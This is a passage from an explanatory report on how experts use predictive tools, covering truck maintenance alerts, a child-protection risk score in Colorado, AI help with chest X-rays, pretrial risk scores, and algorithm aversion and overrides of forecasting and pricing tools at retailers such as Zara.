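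Without the tool, technicians overestimated the chance of a breakdown by at least 10 percentage points in 2.2% of truck-weeks, or about once a year for each truck. Suppose a fault code leads a technician to believe that an engine has a 12% chance of breaking down, when the real chance is 2%. A $450 repair seems worthwhile because the expected loss from a breakdown appears to be $600. The real expected loss is only $100, so the repair wastes $350. If the lack of an alert persuades the technician to wait, the company saves that $350 on average. Avoiding one such repair per truck every year and a half would account for the whole $240 a year.

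When a week passes without a high-severity alert, the average risk of a breakdown falls from 1.5% to about 1.2%. Both figures are too low to justify a typical repair, so the absence of an alert is of very little use to an ideal user. It mainly helps someone who would otherwise have made an unnecessary repair. Flint could have saved money in the same way, by not digging where the model predicted safe pipes.

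Harris and Yellen infer the value of quiet weeks from the kinds of mistakes that disappear in the simulation. They did not separately test how technicians react when no alert appears. A quiet week also doesn't prove that a truck is safe, since nearly four in five breakdowns came without a high-severity alert.

### What would make the estimate wrong

The model assumes that technicians know nothing about a truck's risk beyond what is in the data. In practice, a driver may mention a strange noise, or a technician may see oil under the engine. The model would attribute a repair made for such a reason to an unexplained change in cost. If technicians paid less attention to these clues once they had alerts, the model would include the benefit of following the data more closely but leave out the harm from ignoring the clues.

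Harris and Yellen also excluded same-week sensor readings when estimating technicians' beliefs. Technicians often top up fluids during a repair, which changes that week's readings and can make it look as though the readings prompted the repair. Because of this exclusion, a technician who responded well to a reading on the day it appeared would look less skilled than they were.

Fear of blame could also distort the model's results. Harris and Yellen point out that the lack of an alert might protect technicians from criticism if a truck later breaks down. Technicians might also repair a truck after an alert because they don't want to be caught ignoring it. Both reactions would appear in the model as changes in what technicians believe about the engine. Some of the saving might remain, since repairs would still follow the alerts, but it wouldn't show that technicians had become better at judging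 risk.

The study has no comparison group of similar trucks without the tool. The model adjusts for changes in repair costs but not for changes in the technicians. If they gained experience or training during the year between the two periods, the tool's estimated effect would include any resulting improvement in their decisions.

The first period also has less data, with 4,406 truck-weeks, all in autumn and winter, and roughly 480 repairs. The second has 16,925 truck-weeks and almost 1,800 repairs. Having fewer repairs makes the estimate of technicians' beliefs in the first period less precise, and random errors in that estimate would tend to lower its AUC. Harris and Yellen tested both sets of beliefs on truck-weeks from the two periods combined, and about four-fifths of the full sample comes from the second. Some of the difference between 0.598 and 0.704 could therefore come from the data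 rather than from a change in technicians' beliefs.

The dollar figures are less certain than the improvement in how technicians ranked trucks by risk. They depend on the assumptions that technicians are right about the average risk and that they see some trucks as risk-free. The ranking doesn't depend on either assumption. The dollar figures also depend on the assumed cost of a breakdown, and they include costs that never appear in the company's accounts, such as the strain on a busy workshop. The range of $240 to $480 comes from using two possible breakdown costs, and Harris and Yellen give no margin of error for either figure.

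The estimates have changed from draft to draft. In June 2023, Harris's *Essays in Industrial Organization* reported that the tool closed 79% of the gap between actual and optimal costs. That October, Harris (2023) estimated a saving of $343 to $686 per truck per year, with only 5% more left to save. The January 2024 draft cut the dollar figures by 30%. The June 2023 and January 2024 versions both attribute the whole gain to lower repair costs. Harris (2025) still lists the study as a working paper.

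### Evidence from other fleets

Economists have found larger gains from using truck data to help dispatchers decide where to send each truck. Hubbard found that in 1997, trucks with advanced on-board computers covered 13% more loaded miles per period in use than trucks without them. He attributes this mainly to better dispatching and estimates that it raised the use of capacity across the industry by 3.3%. The average benefit was higher in 1997 than in 1992, and most of it went to trucks hauling goods long distances in ordinary trailers. Companies may therefore take years to get the full benefit of such data, and some may gain little.

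Fleets are adopting AI maintenance tools, though not always with much confidence in them. Heavy Duty Trucking's *How AI Is Transforming Truck Maintenance* describes a parts manager at the carrier Pitt Ohio who is evaluating the technology but is wary of the hype. Transport Topics' *AI Provides a Predictive Edge for Fleet Maintenance* reports that the carrier Knight-Swift uses predictive tools to prevent up to 15 tows a month. As with prevented fires, this figure depends on an estimate of how many tows would have happened without the tools. It also leaves out unnecessary repairs, both those the tools prevented and those they caused.

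A fairer test would give technicians alerts for some trucks and not others, then compare the total cost of repairs and breakdowns. Few companies have enough trucks to do this well. If breakdowns happen at random in 1.5% of truck-weeks and cost $5,000 each, a trial would need more than 5,000 trucks in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a saving of $240 per truck. A fleet of 700 trucks would have to run the trial for about 15 years.

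## Child protection and radiology: experiments with experts who kept the decision

The experiments in child protection and radiology randomly varied when experts saw a prediction, so they had a comparison group, unlike the truck study. The experts were free to ignore the prediction. Social workers in Colorado who could see a risk score seem to have made decisions that kept more children out of hospital. Radiologists were no more accurate on average when they could see an AI's reading of a chest X-ray, although the AI was more accurate than most of them.

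### A risk score for reports of child abuse

Child-protection agencies in the United States receive about four million reports of suspected abuse or neglect a year and can't visit every family. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, tested a risk score in one of Colorado's largest counties. Teams of about five social workers meet there every weekday morning. For each new report, they go over what the caller said, look up the family's history and agree on whether to send an investigator. They send one in about 30% of cases.

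The tool gave each child a score from 1 to 20, based on the chance that the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. That chance was below 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. The score had an AUC of 0.76. Most of its predictive power came from the family's past contact with the agency, and it did not use the new allegation. Workers could already look up nearly all the information behind the score, so it would be almost worthless to an ideal user who had time to read everything, like the truck alerts.

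The trial ran for 17 months from November 2020 and covered 4,681 children. It randomly assigned each household to a group whose scores the teams could see or a group whose scores they could not, and the household kept its assignment if someone reported it again. The same pool of about 170 workers handled both groups. When a score was available, the workers recorded it in their notes at least 73% of the time.

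Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records. They counted six kinds of visit that researchers associate with maltreatment, starting 30 days after the household entered the trial.

| Hospital visits | Average per child without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admissions | 0.543 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injuries | 0.166 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 0.137 | −12% | 0.34 |
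| Drug or alcohol exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.59 |

All six kinds of visit became less common, but none of the declines is statistically significant at the 5% level. Grimon and Mills therefore combined them into an index of harm that weights each kind equally. The index fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about 0.10. For comparison, children who went into foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than the other children.

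The researchers had chosen the six outcomes in advance, but not how to combine them. When they counted each visit only once, the fall was 13% and the p-value rose to 0.10. The clearest effect was among the children who suffered most. The share of children in the worst 1% on the index fell from 1.5% to about 0.6% (p = 0.004), although Grimon and Mills had not planned this test either. For 11% of the children in the treatment group, workers tried to see the score but the tool was temporarily unavailable. Those children fared about as well as the control group, which suggests seeing the score made the difference.

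The agency's own records provide weaker evidence. New reports about the same children fell by 5%, which could easily be due to chance. The trial was too small to detect even a large change in foster placements.

### Better decisions without following the score

Workers did not investigate more children when they could see the scores, and the investigation rate was nearly the same at every score, with or without the tool. State law requires an investigation for some allegations, whatever the family's history, and rules one out for others. Investigators had also seen 30% of the children with the top score during the previous year, so another visit to them might have achieved little. The team needs to know how much an investigation would reduce the danger to a child, and the score estimates only the danger itself.

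The tool seems to have changed which children the teams chose at a given score. Among children the teams chose not to investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the score was available, though this result is marginally significant. When investigators visited, they found injuries on about 11% of the children, compared with 6% in the control group. Both results suggest that the teams became better at telling which children were safe.

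Better targeting could explain the whole benefit only if investigations were very effective. Random assignment should have given the two groups the same level of danger at the start. If, compared with their counterparts in the control group, the 70% of children who were not investigated were safer by 0.06, the 30% who were investigated must have been in greater danger by about 0.14. For average harm to fall by 0.05, these children must still have ended up slightly better off than the investigated children in the control group, so investigations would have had to remove all the extra danger and a little more. Both estimates are imprecise, so the real benefit may be smaller than 0.05.

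The teams' notes suggest how the tool helped. When teams had the score, the share of their notes that mentioned siblings or custody rose by 4.1 percentage points, and the share with words such as "new" or "prior" rose by 4.3 points. Nearly all the reduction in harm came from difficult cases. Harm fell by about 0.10 standard deviations when teams expressed uncertainty in their notes and did not fall otherwise. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers from having to piece together a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed. They can't rule out that any number on the screen would have had the same effect by reminding workers to consider the history.

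In the control group, teams investigated Black children far more often than other children with similar scores. The tool reduced investigations of Black children by an estimated 13 percentage points, although critics of such tools worry that a score trained on past decisions will repeat past discrimination. The estimate is imprecise because the sample included only 170 Black children. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also narrowed by 50% to 80%, but these changes are not statistically significant. Earlier drafts of the paper reported them as highly significant because of an error in using a statistics program.

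### Decisions by the score alone

The researchers could not legally use the score alone to make decisions about some of the families, so they simulated doing so. For the control group, they assumed that the agency would investigate the 30% of children with the highest scores. Where this matched the workers' decision, they used the child's actual outcome. If the workers had investigated a child with a lower score, the researchers assumed that the child would have done just as well without the investigation. If the workers had not investigated a child in the top 30%, the researchers tried a range of possible benefits from an investigation.

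The assumption that skipped visits do no harm favours the score. Even so, workers with the tool did slightly better than the score alone, unless an investigation reduced harm by more than about one standard deviation, which is twice the gap between children in foster care and the rest. But the difference was not statistically significant. Grimon and Mills conclude in their abstract that people and algorithm together would outperform automation, but the simulation shows only that automation would probably not have done better.

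The researchers also considered a rule that would force teams to investigate every child with a very high score, as Pittsburgh has done. Among children with a score of 20 whom workers did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average in the control group, but only 0.1 above when teams had the tool. Forced investigations might therefore have helped children whose teams could not see the score, but there was little left to gain when teams could see it. Deciding by score alone would also have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children than the workers' own judgement did, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm.

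The tool cost about $280,000 to develop and run for two years. Grimon and Mills estimate that it kept about 20 children out of the worst 1%, and that each of these cases saved $62,500 in public spending on health, special education and criminal justice. The total of $1.25 million is more than four times the cost, and five children would be enough to break even. Given the margin of error, the number of children could be from about 6 to 34. But they assume that keeping a child out of the worst 1% saves the full public cost of maltreatment, and many of these children may have already suffered maltreatment before the trial.

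### Radiologists with an AI's second opinion

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. Depending on the experimental condition, the radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. They then estimated the probability of each medical condition and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

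Radiologists differ greatly in skill, so the researchers compared each one's performance under different conditions. In the largest part of the experiment, 159 radiologists read each patient's X-ray only once, with a different set of patients for each condition. Another 33, from a hospital group in Vietnam, read every X-ray under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings. The remaining 35 read each X-ray without the AI and then again with it.

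The main results are for two broad findings, an abnormally opaque area in the lungs and an abnormality of the heart or the middle of the chest. There is often no definitive test for such conditions, so the researchers asked five chest specialists at Mount Sinai how likely each condition was, and counted it as present if their average estimate was above 50%. Accuracy therefore means agreement with this panel. The results were similar when the researchers set the standard in several other ways.

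The AI had an AUC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. It based its predictions on the X-ray alone, while the radiologists could also use the clinical history, which reduced their average error by 4%. Statistically combining the AI's prediction with a radiologist's reading raised the AUC to 0.88.

Seeing the AI's predictions moved radiologists' estimates 18% closer to those predictions, but their average accuracy did not improve because gains in some cases were cancelled out by losses in others. They also took about 4% longer. Accuracy improved when the AI gave a condition a very low probability, and when the radiologist would otherwise have been unsure. It fell when the AI's prediction was in the middle of the range, and when the radiologist had been confident that the condition was absent.

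### Counting the same evidence twice

To find out why uncertain predictions did harm, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists changed their estimates. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. In the version that fitted best,

log-odds after seeing the AI = 0.88 × own log-odds + 0.26 × evidence from the AI.

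The evidence from the AI is the log-odds of its prediction minus the log-odds of the base rate. If the AI and the radiologist had independent information, a correct update would add this evidence to the log-odds of the radiologist's own assessment, giving each a weight of 1. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of only about a quarter. Giving it too little weight can't explain the harm by itself, because that only reduces the gain.

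The radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, even though both came largely from the same image. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist notices a shadow and puts the probability at 30%, and the AI gives the same figure because of the same shadow. The AI has added no information, so the estimate should stay at 30%. Someone who treats the two readings as independent and gives both full weight would raise it to 62%. With the weights in the fitted model, the estimate rises to about 40%, which is still too high.

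Agarwal and colleagues sorted readings by whether treating the AI as independent would lead to the right adjustment. The table shows the change in average error. Error is the gap between a radiologist's estimate and the panel's verdict, and it averaged 0.22 across the whole experiment on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Adjustment if the AI is treated as independent | Share of readings | Change in error for an ideal user | Change in error for the radiologists |
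|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction and not too large | 25% | −0.208 | −0.095 |
| Right direction but too large | 52% | −0.010 | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 23% | −0.085 | +0.042 |

Weighted by their shares, the radiologists' gains and losses add up to almost zero, so the AI gave them almost no benefit on average. By the same calculation, an ideal user would have used it to cut the average error by about 0.08, or roughly a third.

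About 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI, but it is hard to tell in advance who will. Agarwal and colleagues cite a later analysis of their data by Yu and co-authors, which found that neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted who would improve. They also cite Martin (2026), who found larger gains among radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically.

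If people combine evidence badly, it may be better to divide the cases between them and the AI. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the cheapest arrangement for detecting opaque areas in the lungs, assuming that a radiologist's reading costs $10. If missing a case costs less than $100, the AI should read almost every X-ray alone. As the cost of a miss rises, radiologists should read more of the X-rays, up to 51%, and most of those without seeing the AI's prediction. The arrangement with the fewest costly errors would also save $4.90 per patient compared with having a radiologist read every X-ray.

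This calculation covers one condition at a time and assumes that radiologists would behave as they did in the experiment. They might read differently if they knew the AI had already removed the easy cases. The AI also came from a 2019 research project, and one part of the work took place from January to May 2022 (Agarwal 2023, *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence*). A more accurate AI would probably justify leaving more X-rays to it, but radiologists could still double-count evidence from any system that analyzes the same image.

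Before they started, the radiologists studied 50 examples of the AI's output and had to pass a comprehension test, and about 60% had already used AI tools. Paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference. But the experiment gives little evidence about whether they would do better with practice, such as a year of using the same tool and finding out when it was wrong.

### What a signal adds to an expert's own judgement

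An accurate signal may be of little use to someone who already knows most of what it contains. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-making*, propose a measure of what a signal could add. They start with the decisions people make without it, on the grounds that any information people use should show up in what they decide. They then work out how well an ideal user could do with those decisions as the only clue, and how well with the signal as well. The added value is

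R(decisions and signal) − R(decisions),

where R is the highest average payoff that an ideal user could achieve with the information in brackets.

To test the measure, Guo and colleagues asked 421 people to estimate the prices of houses in Ames, Iowa. Participants saw six facts about each house, but the researchers had disguised two of them, the year of remodelling and the quality of the materials, to make them hard to interpret. One AI model used all six facts, with some noise added, and another used only the four undisguised facts. The two models were about equally accurate. The model with all six facts had a higher added value on the measure because its predictions contained information missing from people's own estimates.

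Participants estimated each price without help, then revised their estimate after seeing a model's prediction. The model with the higher added value reduced their average error by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 5.7 for the other model. The difference is small, but it could not have been predicted from the models' accuracy alone.

How the researchers explained the prediction mattered more. With the better model, showing the prediction without an explanation reduced the error by 6.5 points. Including a standard display of how much each fact had affected the prediction lowered the reduction to 5.2 points. Adding a display that highlighted the facts people tended to miss raised it to 7.1 points.

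A score that only summarizes records already available to a child-protection team can also have a high added value, if the team is hurried and its decisions don't reflect what is in the family's file. But a low added value doesn't prove that people used the signal, because they may have had equivalent information from another source.

The AI could have added a good deal to the radiologists' judgement, but they did not benefit from it, which shows that added value is only a potential gain. The child-protection workers may have found their tool easier to use because the score covered the family's history while the caller's account covered the present. The radiologists had to combine two readings of the same image, and they counted evidence twice even though they knew the AI used only the X-ray.

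Grimon and Mills also think leaving the allegation out of the score helped, because it made clear where the workers' own judgement was needed. Neither experiment varied the amount of overlap, so this explanation is untested. The social workers also decided in teams, while the radiologists worked alone. The child-protection result was only just significant, so part of the contrast could be due to chance.

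### Judges and the share of cases with a score

In parts of the United States, judges receive a risk score when deciding whether to release someone before trial. The two studies that Harris and Yellen cite found no evidence that such scores improved outcomes. Grimon and Mills cite Albright's study of bail decisions in Kentucky as an example of people overriding recommendations in ways that reinforce existing biases.

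*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) examines a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a single judge saw a score called the Public Safety Assessment in even-numbered cases but not in odd-numbered ones. The recommendation based on the score matched the recorded outcome in only about 54% of cases, so following it more closely would not necessarily have improved decisions. This figure is also hard to interpret, because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released.

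Raji and Liu mainly worry that the trial's design may have affected how the judge used the score. A judge who sees a score in only half of all cases may stick to familiar habits and largely ignore it, but might rely on it much more if it came with every case. Comparing cases with and without the score would then underestimate the effect of providing it in every case.

Suppose that always following the score would raise the detention rate by 30 percentage points. A judge follows it 20% of the time when almost no cases have a score, and this rate rises by 0.6 percentage points for each additional 1% of cases that have one. When half the cases have a score, the judge follows it 50% of the time, and the trial finds an increase of 15 points. When all cases have one, the judge follows it 80% of the time, and the increase is 24 points.

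A trial that shows the score in half the cases can also overestimate its effect, because a judge with limited time or jail space may start ignoring high-risk warnings as they become more frequent. A judge who can see the score's mistakes will also trust it less if its error rate is higher, so the result depends on which version of the tool the researchers test and where they set its threshold.

Raji and Liu used the Dane County data to simulate what would happen if judges behaved in these ways. Changing how the cases with scores were divided among judges altered the estimated effect on decisions by a factor of up to ten for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. Raji and Liu made up the rules the simulated judges followed, so the results show how large the error in a trial could be but don't measure the error in the Dane County trial. The original researchers had checked whether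 the score in one case affected decisions in others and found no significant effect. But their test only rearranged the order of the cases, so it could not detect a habit that depends on the overall share of cases with a score.

The radiology experiment is somewhat reassuring on this point. Agarwal and colleagues compared radiologists using only the first set of X-rays each one read, when one group had seen the AI's predictions for every patient and the other had seen none. The results were statistically indistinguishable from those of the whole experiment, though habits may take longer than a single session to form.

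In Colorado, teams constantly switched between families with a score and families without one. Grimon and Mills found no sign that children in the control group did worse on days when more of the other families had scores, but the estimates were imprecise. If workers learned from the tool and applied what they learned to families without scores, the trial would underestimate the benefit. Interviews with workers suggested that they had not consciously done so.

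Raji and Liu recommend varying the share of cases in which each decision maker sees a score. Some judges would see it in every case, some in none, and others in only a portion. This requires many decision makers, and the Dane County trial had only one. It would also have been difficult in Colorado, where team members changed from day to day.

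## Planners and store managers: using a forecast they have seen fail

Someone who orders stock for a chain of shops usually finds out within weeks how far off the sales forecast was. Most companies let planners and store managers override a forecast, or the computer's recommendation based on it. If they override good advice along with bad, the company loses some of what the tool could have saved.

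People ignore a useful signal for different reasons. Some lost confidence in it after watching it fail, which is algorithm aversion in the strict sense. Others are attached to an older method. Still others have information that the tool lacks, and their overrides can raise profits.

### Betting on a model or on oneself

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five experiments in which people chose which forecasts would determine their pay. In the first, 361 participants in a university laboratory played admissions officers. They saw eight facts about each MBA applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted the applicant's later percentile rank among classmates. A statistical model also predicted each applicant's rank from the same facts.

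The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups of about 90. The first group made 15 forecasts and learned how accurate they were, the second watched the model make 15, the third did both, and the fourth did neither. Everyone then chose either the model's forecasts or their own for ten more applicants. Each forecast within five percentiles of the truth earned $1.

People who had seen the model's results were much less likely to bet on it. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both the model's and the human's results had seen the model do better, but they were still among the least likely to choose it. Seeing a human's errors did not significantly reduce the share who chose the human.

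Later experiments replaced the participant's own forecasts with another participant's, or changed the task to ranking US states by their number of departing airline passengers.

| Task and alternative to the model | Participants | Average pay from the model | Average pay from the human | Fall in share choosing the model (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBA students, own forecasts | 361 | $1.78 | $1.38 | 40 points |
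| MBA students, another participant's forecasts | 354 | $1.79 | $1.38 | 23 points |
| Airline passengers, own forecasts | 410 | $0.48 | $0.31 | 13 points |
| Airline passengers, repeat | 1,036 | $0.49 | $0.30 | 15 points |

The last column compares people who saw both the model and the human perform with people who did not see the model. The figures are estimates calculated from the sample sizes and test statistics that Dietvorst and colleagues report. In the remaining experiment, all 206 participants saw both sets of results, and the researchers varied the pay rule. People bet on their own forecasts more often when the rule made it easier for a forecast to win, because the easier rule raised their confidence in those forecasts.

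The fall was smaller in the airline task, where the human forecasts had almost twice the error of the model's, compared with 15% to 29% more in the MBA task. People may therefore respond to a model's advantage once it is large enough, although the airline participants were also older, took part online and bet on one forecast instead of ten. In the first airline experiment, the fall was not statistically significant among participants who had seen the model do better. The researchers repeated that experiment with a larger sample, because similar earlier studies had given some weaker results, and found the effect again.

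### Expectations that were too high

Losing some confidence in the model was reasonable, because people had expected far too much of it. In the first experiment, participants who had seen no results guessed that the model would be within five percentiles 47% of the time and that they themselves would be 37% of the time. Judging from average pay, the true rates were about 18% and 14%. Participants who had watched only the model put its rate at 28% and their own at 33%. Seeing its results had brought their estimate for the model closer to the truth but had only slightly lowered their estimate for themselves, so they now believed they were better than the model.

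Participants who saw both sets of results still thought, on average, that the model's forecasts would be within five percentiles more often than their own. But they were about equally confident in the two, and most people with equal confidence chose the human forecasts. Choosing their own forecasts cost participants an average of 40 cents, or 22% of what they would have earned by using the model's.

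In the airline task, Dietvorst and colleagues found that every group they asked thought the model more likely than a human to make a perfect prediction. This contradicts an older explanation, that people avoid algorithms because they think only a human can be perfect. Participants also thought that humans were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. That might be a sensible reason to prefer a person over a long period, but nobody in these experiments received feedback during the forecasts that counted.

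The 2015 paper measured the effect of seeing an algorithm make mistakes, so its results don't show that people dislike algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, report that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement, and point out that other researchers often cite the 2015 paper as if it measured how often people use algorithms.

A later experiment with 2,014 people also suggests that some apparent aversion to algorithms is a preference for one's own judgement. When participants could replace their own forecasts with an algorithm's, 46% did so, but only 21% did so when the alternative was another person's forecasts. They knew that both sources had the same average error.

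### The option to adjust

That experiment supplemented *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), which tested whether people would use an imperfect model if they could change its output. Participants used nine facts about each high-school student to predict how the student had ranked on a mathematics test. The researchers told them that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, then let them choose between the model and their own forecasts.

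| What participants could do with the model's forecasts | Share choosing the model, laboratory | Share choosing the model, online |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Adjust each one by up to 5 percentiles | – | 71% |
| Adjust each one by up to 2 percentiles | – | 68% |
| Replace 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | – |

The laboratory experiment had 288 participants, including a group who saw the model's forecasts and could use them however they liked. The online experiment had 816. Almost as many people chose to use the model when they could adjust its forecasts by two percentiles as when they could adjust them by ten, even though two percentiles is very small compared with the average error of 17.5. In both experiments, people who could adjust the forecasts made smaller errors and earned larger bonuses.

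A third experiment tested whether 818 people would keep using the model after seeing their results. The researchers assigned each person a method for the first round of ten forecasts. Everyone then learned how large the errors had been and chose a method for a second round. More than 80% of each group chose to use the model in some way.

In the second round, the average error was 24.5 percentiles for people who used only their own forecasts and 20.3 for those who adjusted the model's forecasts freely. It was 17.9 for those who could adjust the model's forecasts by up to ten percentiles and 18.2 for those who left them unchanged, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People had chosen their own methods, so some of the differences could reflect who chose each method. But people randomly offered limited adjustment also did better than those randomly offered unlimited adjustment.

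On these figures, letting people adjust the model reduces the average error by roughly 1.6 percentiles. If 47% of people use a fixed model and the others rely on themselves, the average error is about 21.5 percentiles. If 70% use a model they can adjust by up to ten percentiles, the average error is about 19.9. Most of the improvement comes from more people using the model, since the adjustments barely change its accuracy.

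The money at stake was small. In the first round of the third experiment, participants who could adjust the model's forecasts without limit earned an average bonus of 18 cents, compared with 19 cents for the other groups. Dietvorst and colleagues also acknowledge that professional forecasters might behave differently. Their participants were given the same facts the model used, so they had no special knowledge to contribute. When forecasters have important information that the model lacks, a tight limit on adjustments could make forecasts worse.

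### Merchants who overrode a stocking tool

The buyers at a car-parts retailer, called merchants, do have such knowledge. They talk to suppliers and hear about new products before there are any sales to analyse. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, tested letting merchants override a data-driven stocking tool. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

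The merchants' overrides increased profitability for parts whose sales were still growing but reduced it for mature and declining parts. A tool that learns from past sales has little data on a new part, while a merchant may know which car models will soon need it. The merchant has less to add once the part has years of sales data. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) suggests dividing the work accordingly, with buyers choosing which products to stock and the algorithm allocating them to stores.

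A later experiment at a spare-parts chain had the opposite overall result. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, 2025) let merchants change the sales forecast that went into an inventory algorithm. Profitability was 4.92% higher on average than with full automation. Their web appendix lists 17,476 products, 96 suppliers and 24 merchants.

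Only 521 of these products, or 3%, were in the growth stage. If they also earned 3% of the profits, their profits would have had to more than double to account for the whole gain. The merchants therefore probably improved their decisions about established products too, which they had failed to do in the earlier experiment.

The difference may come from what the merchants were allowed to change. A merchant who overrides a stocking decision has to judge future demand and turn that judgment into a stocking decision, while one who changes only the forecast leaves the second step to the algorithm. This explanation is plausible but untested, because both experiments compared overrides with automation, not the two kinds of override with each other. The later experiment had only 24 merchants, so its result may also depend on the skill of a few of them.

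The 2025 experiment measured both forecast accuracy and profit, and found that better accuracy need not mean higher profit. A company that judges its planners' adjustments only by forecast error could therefore reward adjustments that don't raise profit.

### Price cuts at Zara

Zara, the Spanish fashion retailer, holds clearance sales at the end of each season, and a manager for each country decides each week how far to cut prices. In 2008 the company tested a tool that forecasts demand and recommends the prices that would bring in the most revenue. Clearance revenue rose by 5.8% in the two pilot countries. Zara then introduced the tool elsewhere but left the final decision to the country managers, expecting them to follow its recommendations because their pay depended on revenue.

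Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, found that Zara's managers often didn't follow a tool's price recommendations. In the winter sales of 2010, managers in countries where Zara owned the stores followed 61.0% of the recommendations, and managers of franchises followed 46.4%. When they didn't follow a recommendation, they usually set a lower price. The tool's median recommended price cut in a given week was zero, while the managers' median cut was 20%.

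Before they had the tool, managers cut a price when stock seemed likely to be left over after the sale. They also merged price categories, which left them with fewer prices to set. Neither habit maximises revenue. Suppose a shop has 100 coats left and could sell 80 at €30 or all 100 at €20. The higher price brings in €2,400 rather than €2,000, even though 20 coats go unsold.

Managers' overrides followed their old habits. In countries with company-owned stores, an override was 0.9 percentage points more likely for each additional week the stock was expected to last, and 2.6 points more likely for each additional price category. The tool already had the stock and sales figures behind these patterns, so managers who reacted to those figures were not adding information. But the tool may overestimate demand for some slow-selling products, and managers would be right to distrust its recommendations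 for those.

Zara later changed the display twice without changing how the tool set prices. In 2011 it began showing managers their clearance revenue as a share of what the initial stock would have earned at full price. This had no significant effect. In 2012 it added each manager's figure for the same week of the previous year, and franchise managers' adherence rose by about 9.5 points relative to managers in the other countries.

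Adherence rose by 15 points among the franchise managers who had followed the tool least, but fell among those who had followed it most. Some of that pattern could be chance, since people with unusually low or high figures in one period tend to be closer to average in the next. The company also changed the display for everyone at once, so the comparison is valid only if adherence in the two kinds of country would otherwise have changed in the same way.

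Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca tried to explain why managers overrode the tool, but did not estimate what the overrides cost. Zara's revenue measure improved overall between 2010 and 2013 as adherence rose, but other things may have changed over those three years. The Zara study is also weak evidence of algorithm aversion in the strict sense, because it did not examine whether managers had seen the tool make mistakes. The managers may have kept to a method they knew, much as Flint's contractor ignored the city's pipe model.

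### When an override is worth making

An override is like an alarm the manager raises about the tool, so the cost-loss rule applies to it too. Suppose a well-informed override gains 10 on average and a mistaken one loses 4. Letting managers override the tool is then worthwhile if more than 4/(10 + 4), or 29%, of their overrides are well informed. A company can therefore gain from allowing overrides even if most are mistaken, provided the good ones are valuable enough. The 2020 experiment suggests that merchants' overrides were worth allowing for new parts but not for old ones.

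Planners have good and bad reasons to adjust a forecast. Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov describe forecasters who adjust for events that could suddenly change demand, such as an interruption to supply or a competitor's move. Fildes and Goodwin note that planners may use information from sales and marketing, but may also adjust because of a large error in the previous forecast or their own optimism. A large error in the previous forecast is a reason to change the next one only if the cause is still present.

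Some departures from a tool's advice seem to have no such justification. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment on automatic reordering, found that store managers constantly put off orders the system recommended and rushed to place orders it didn't. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca also cite a consumer electronics company whose experts were overriding an inventory tool more than 80% of the time after a year. Frequent overriding doesn't by itself show that the experts were wrong, since the tool may have been poor. In several other studies the pair cite, companies improved their algorithms after learning why people departed from them.

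Limiting adjustments is a common recommendation. *Against Your Better Judgment?*, which surveyed 149 forecasters and examined four organisations in depth, concluded that limits would make many organisations' forecasts more accurate. But the best kind of limit depends on why people intervene. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite one study in which departures from a recommendation helped only when they were small, and another in which they helped only when large. A cap of two percentiles did no harm in the test-score experiments, where nobody had extra information, but a similar cap on a sales forecast would stop a planner from allowing for a competitor's closure.

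A company could instead block particular overrides. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues studied the online retailer Zalando, where algorithms price most products and managers can override them. In two field experiments, overrides could reduce profits, especially the ones the researchers had predicted would perform poorly. If a company can predict which overrides will do badly, it can block those and still let managers use what they know.

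This evidence suggests that planners and managers often override a tool out of habit or overreaction when it has good data, but often have sensible reasons when it doesn't. A company can't tell which is happening from the override rate alone. It would have to record the reason for each override and compare the results with what the tool's advice would have earned, ideally by randomly refusing some overrides.

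### Following a tool too readily

People can also trust a tool too much. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite experiments by Dijkstra in which people preferred an algorithm's advice even when it was wrong. At Zara, franchise managers were 1.5 percentage points less likely to override the tool for each additional price category they had to handle, though the statistical evidence is weak. Managers who follow the tool to save time will also accept its errors.

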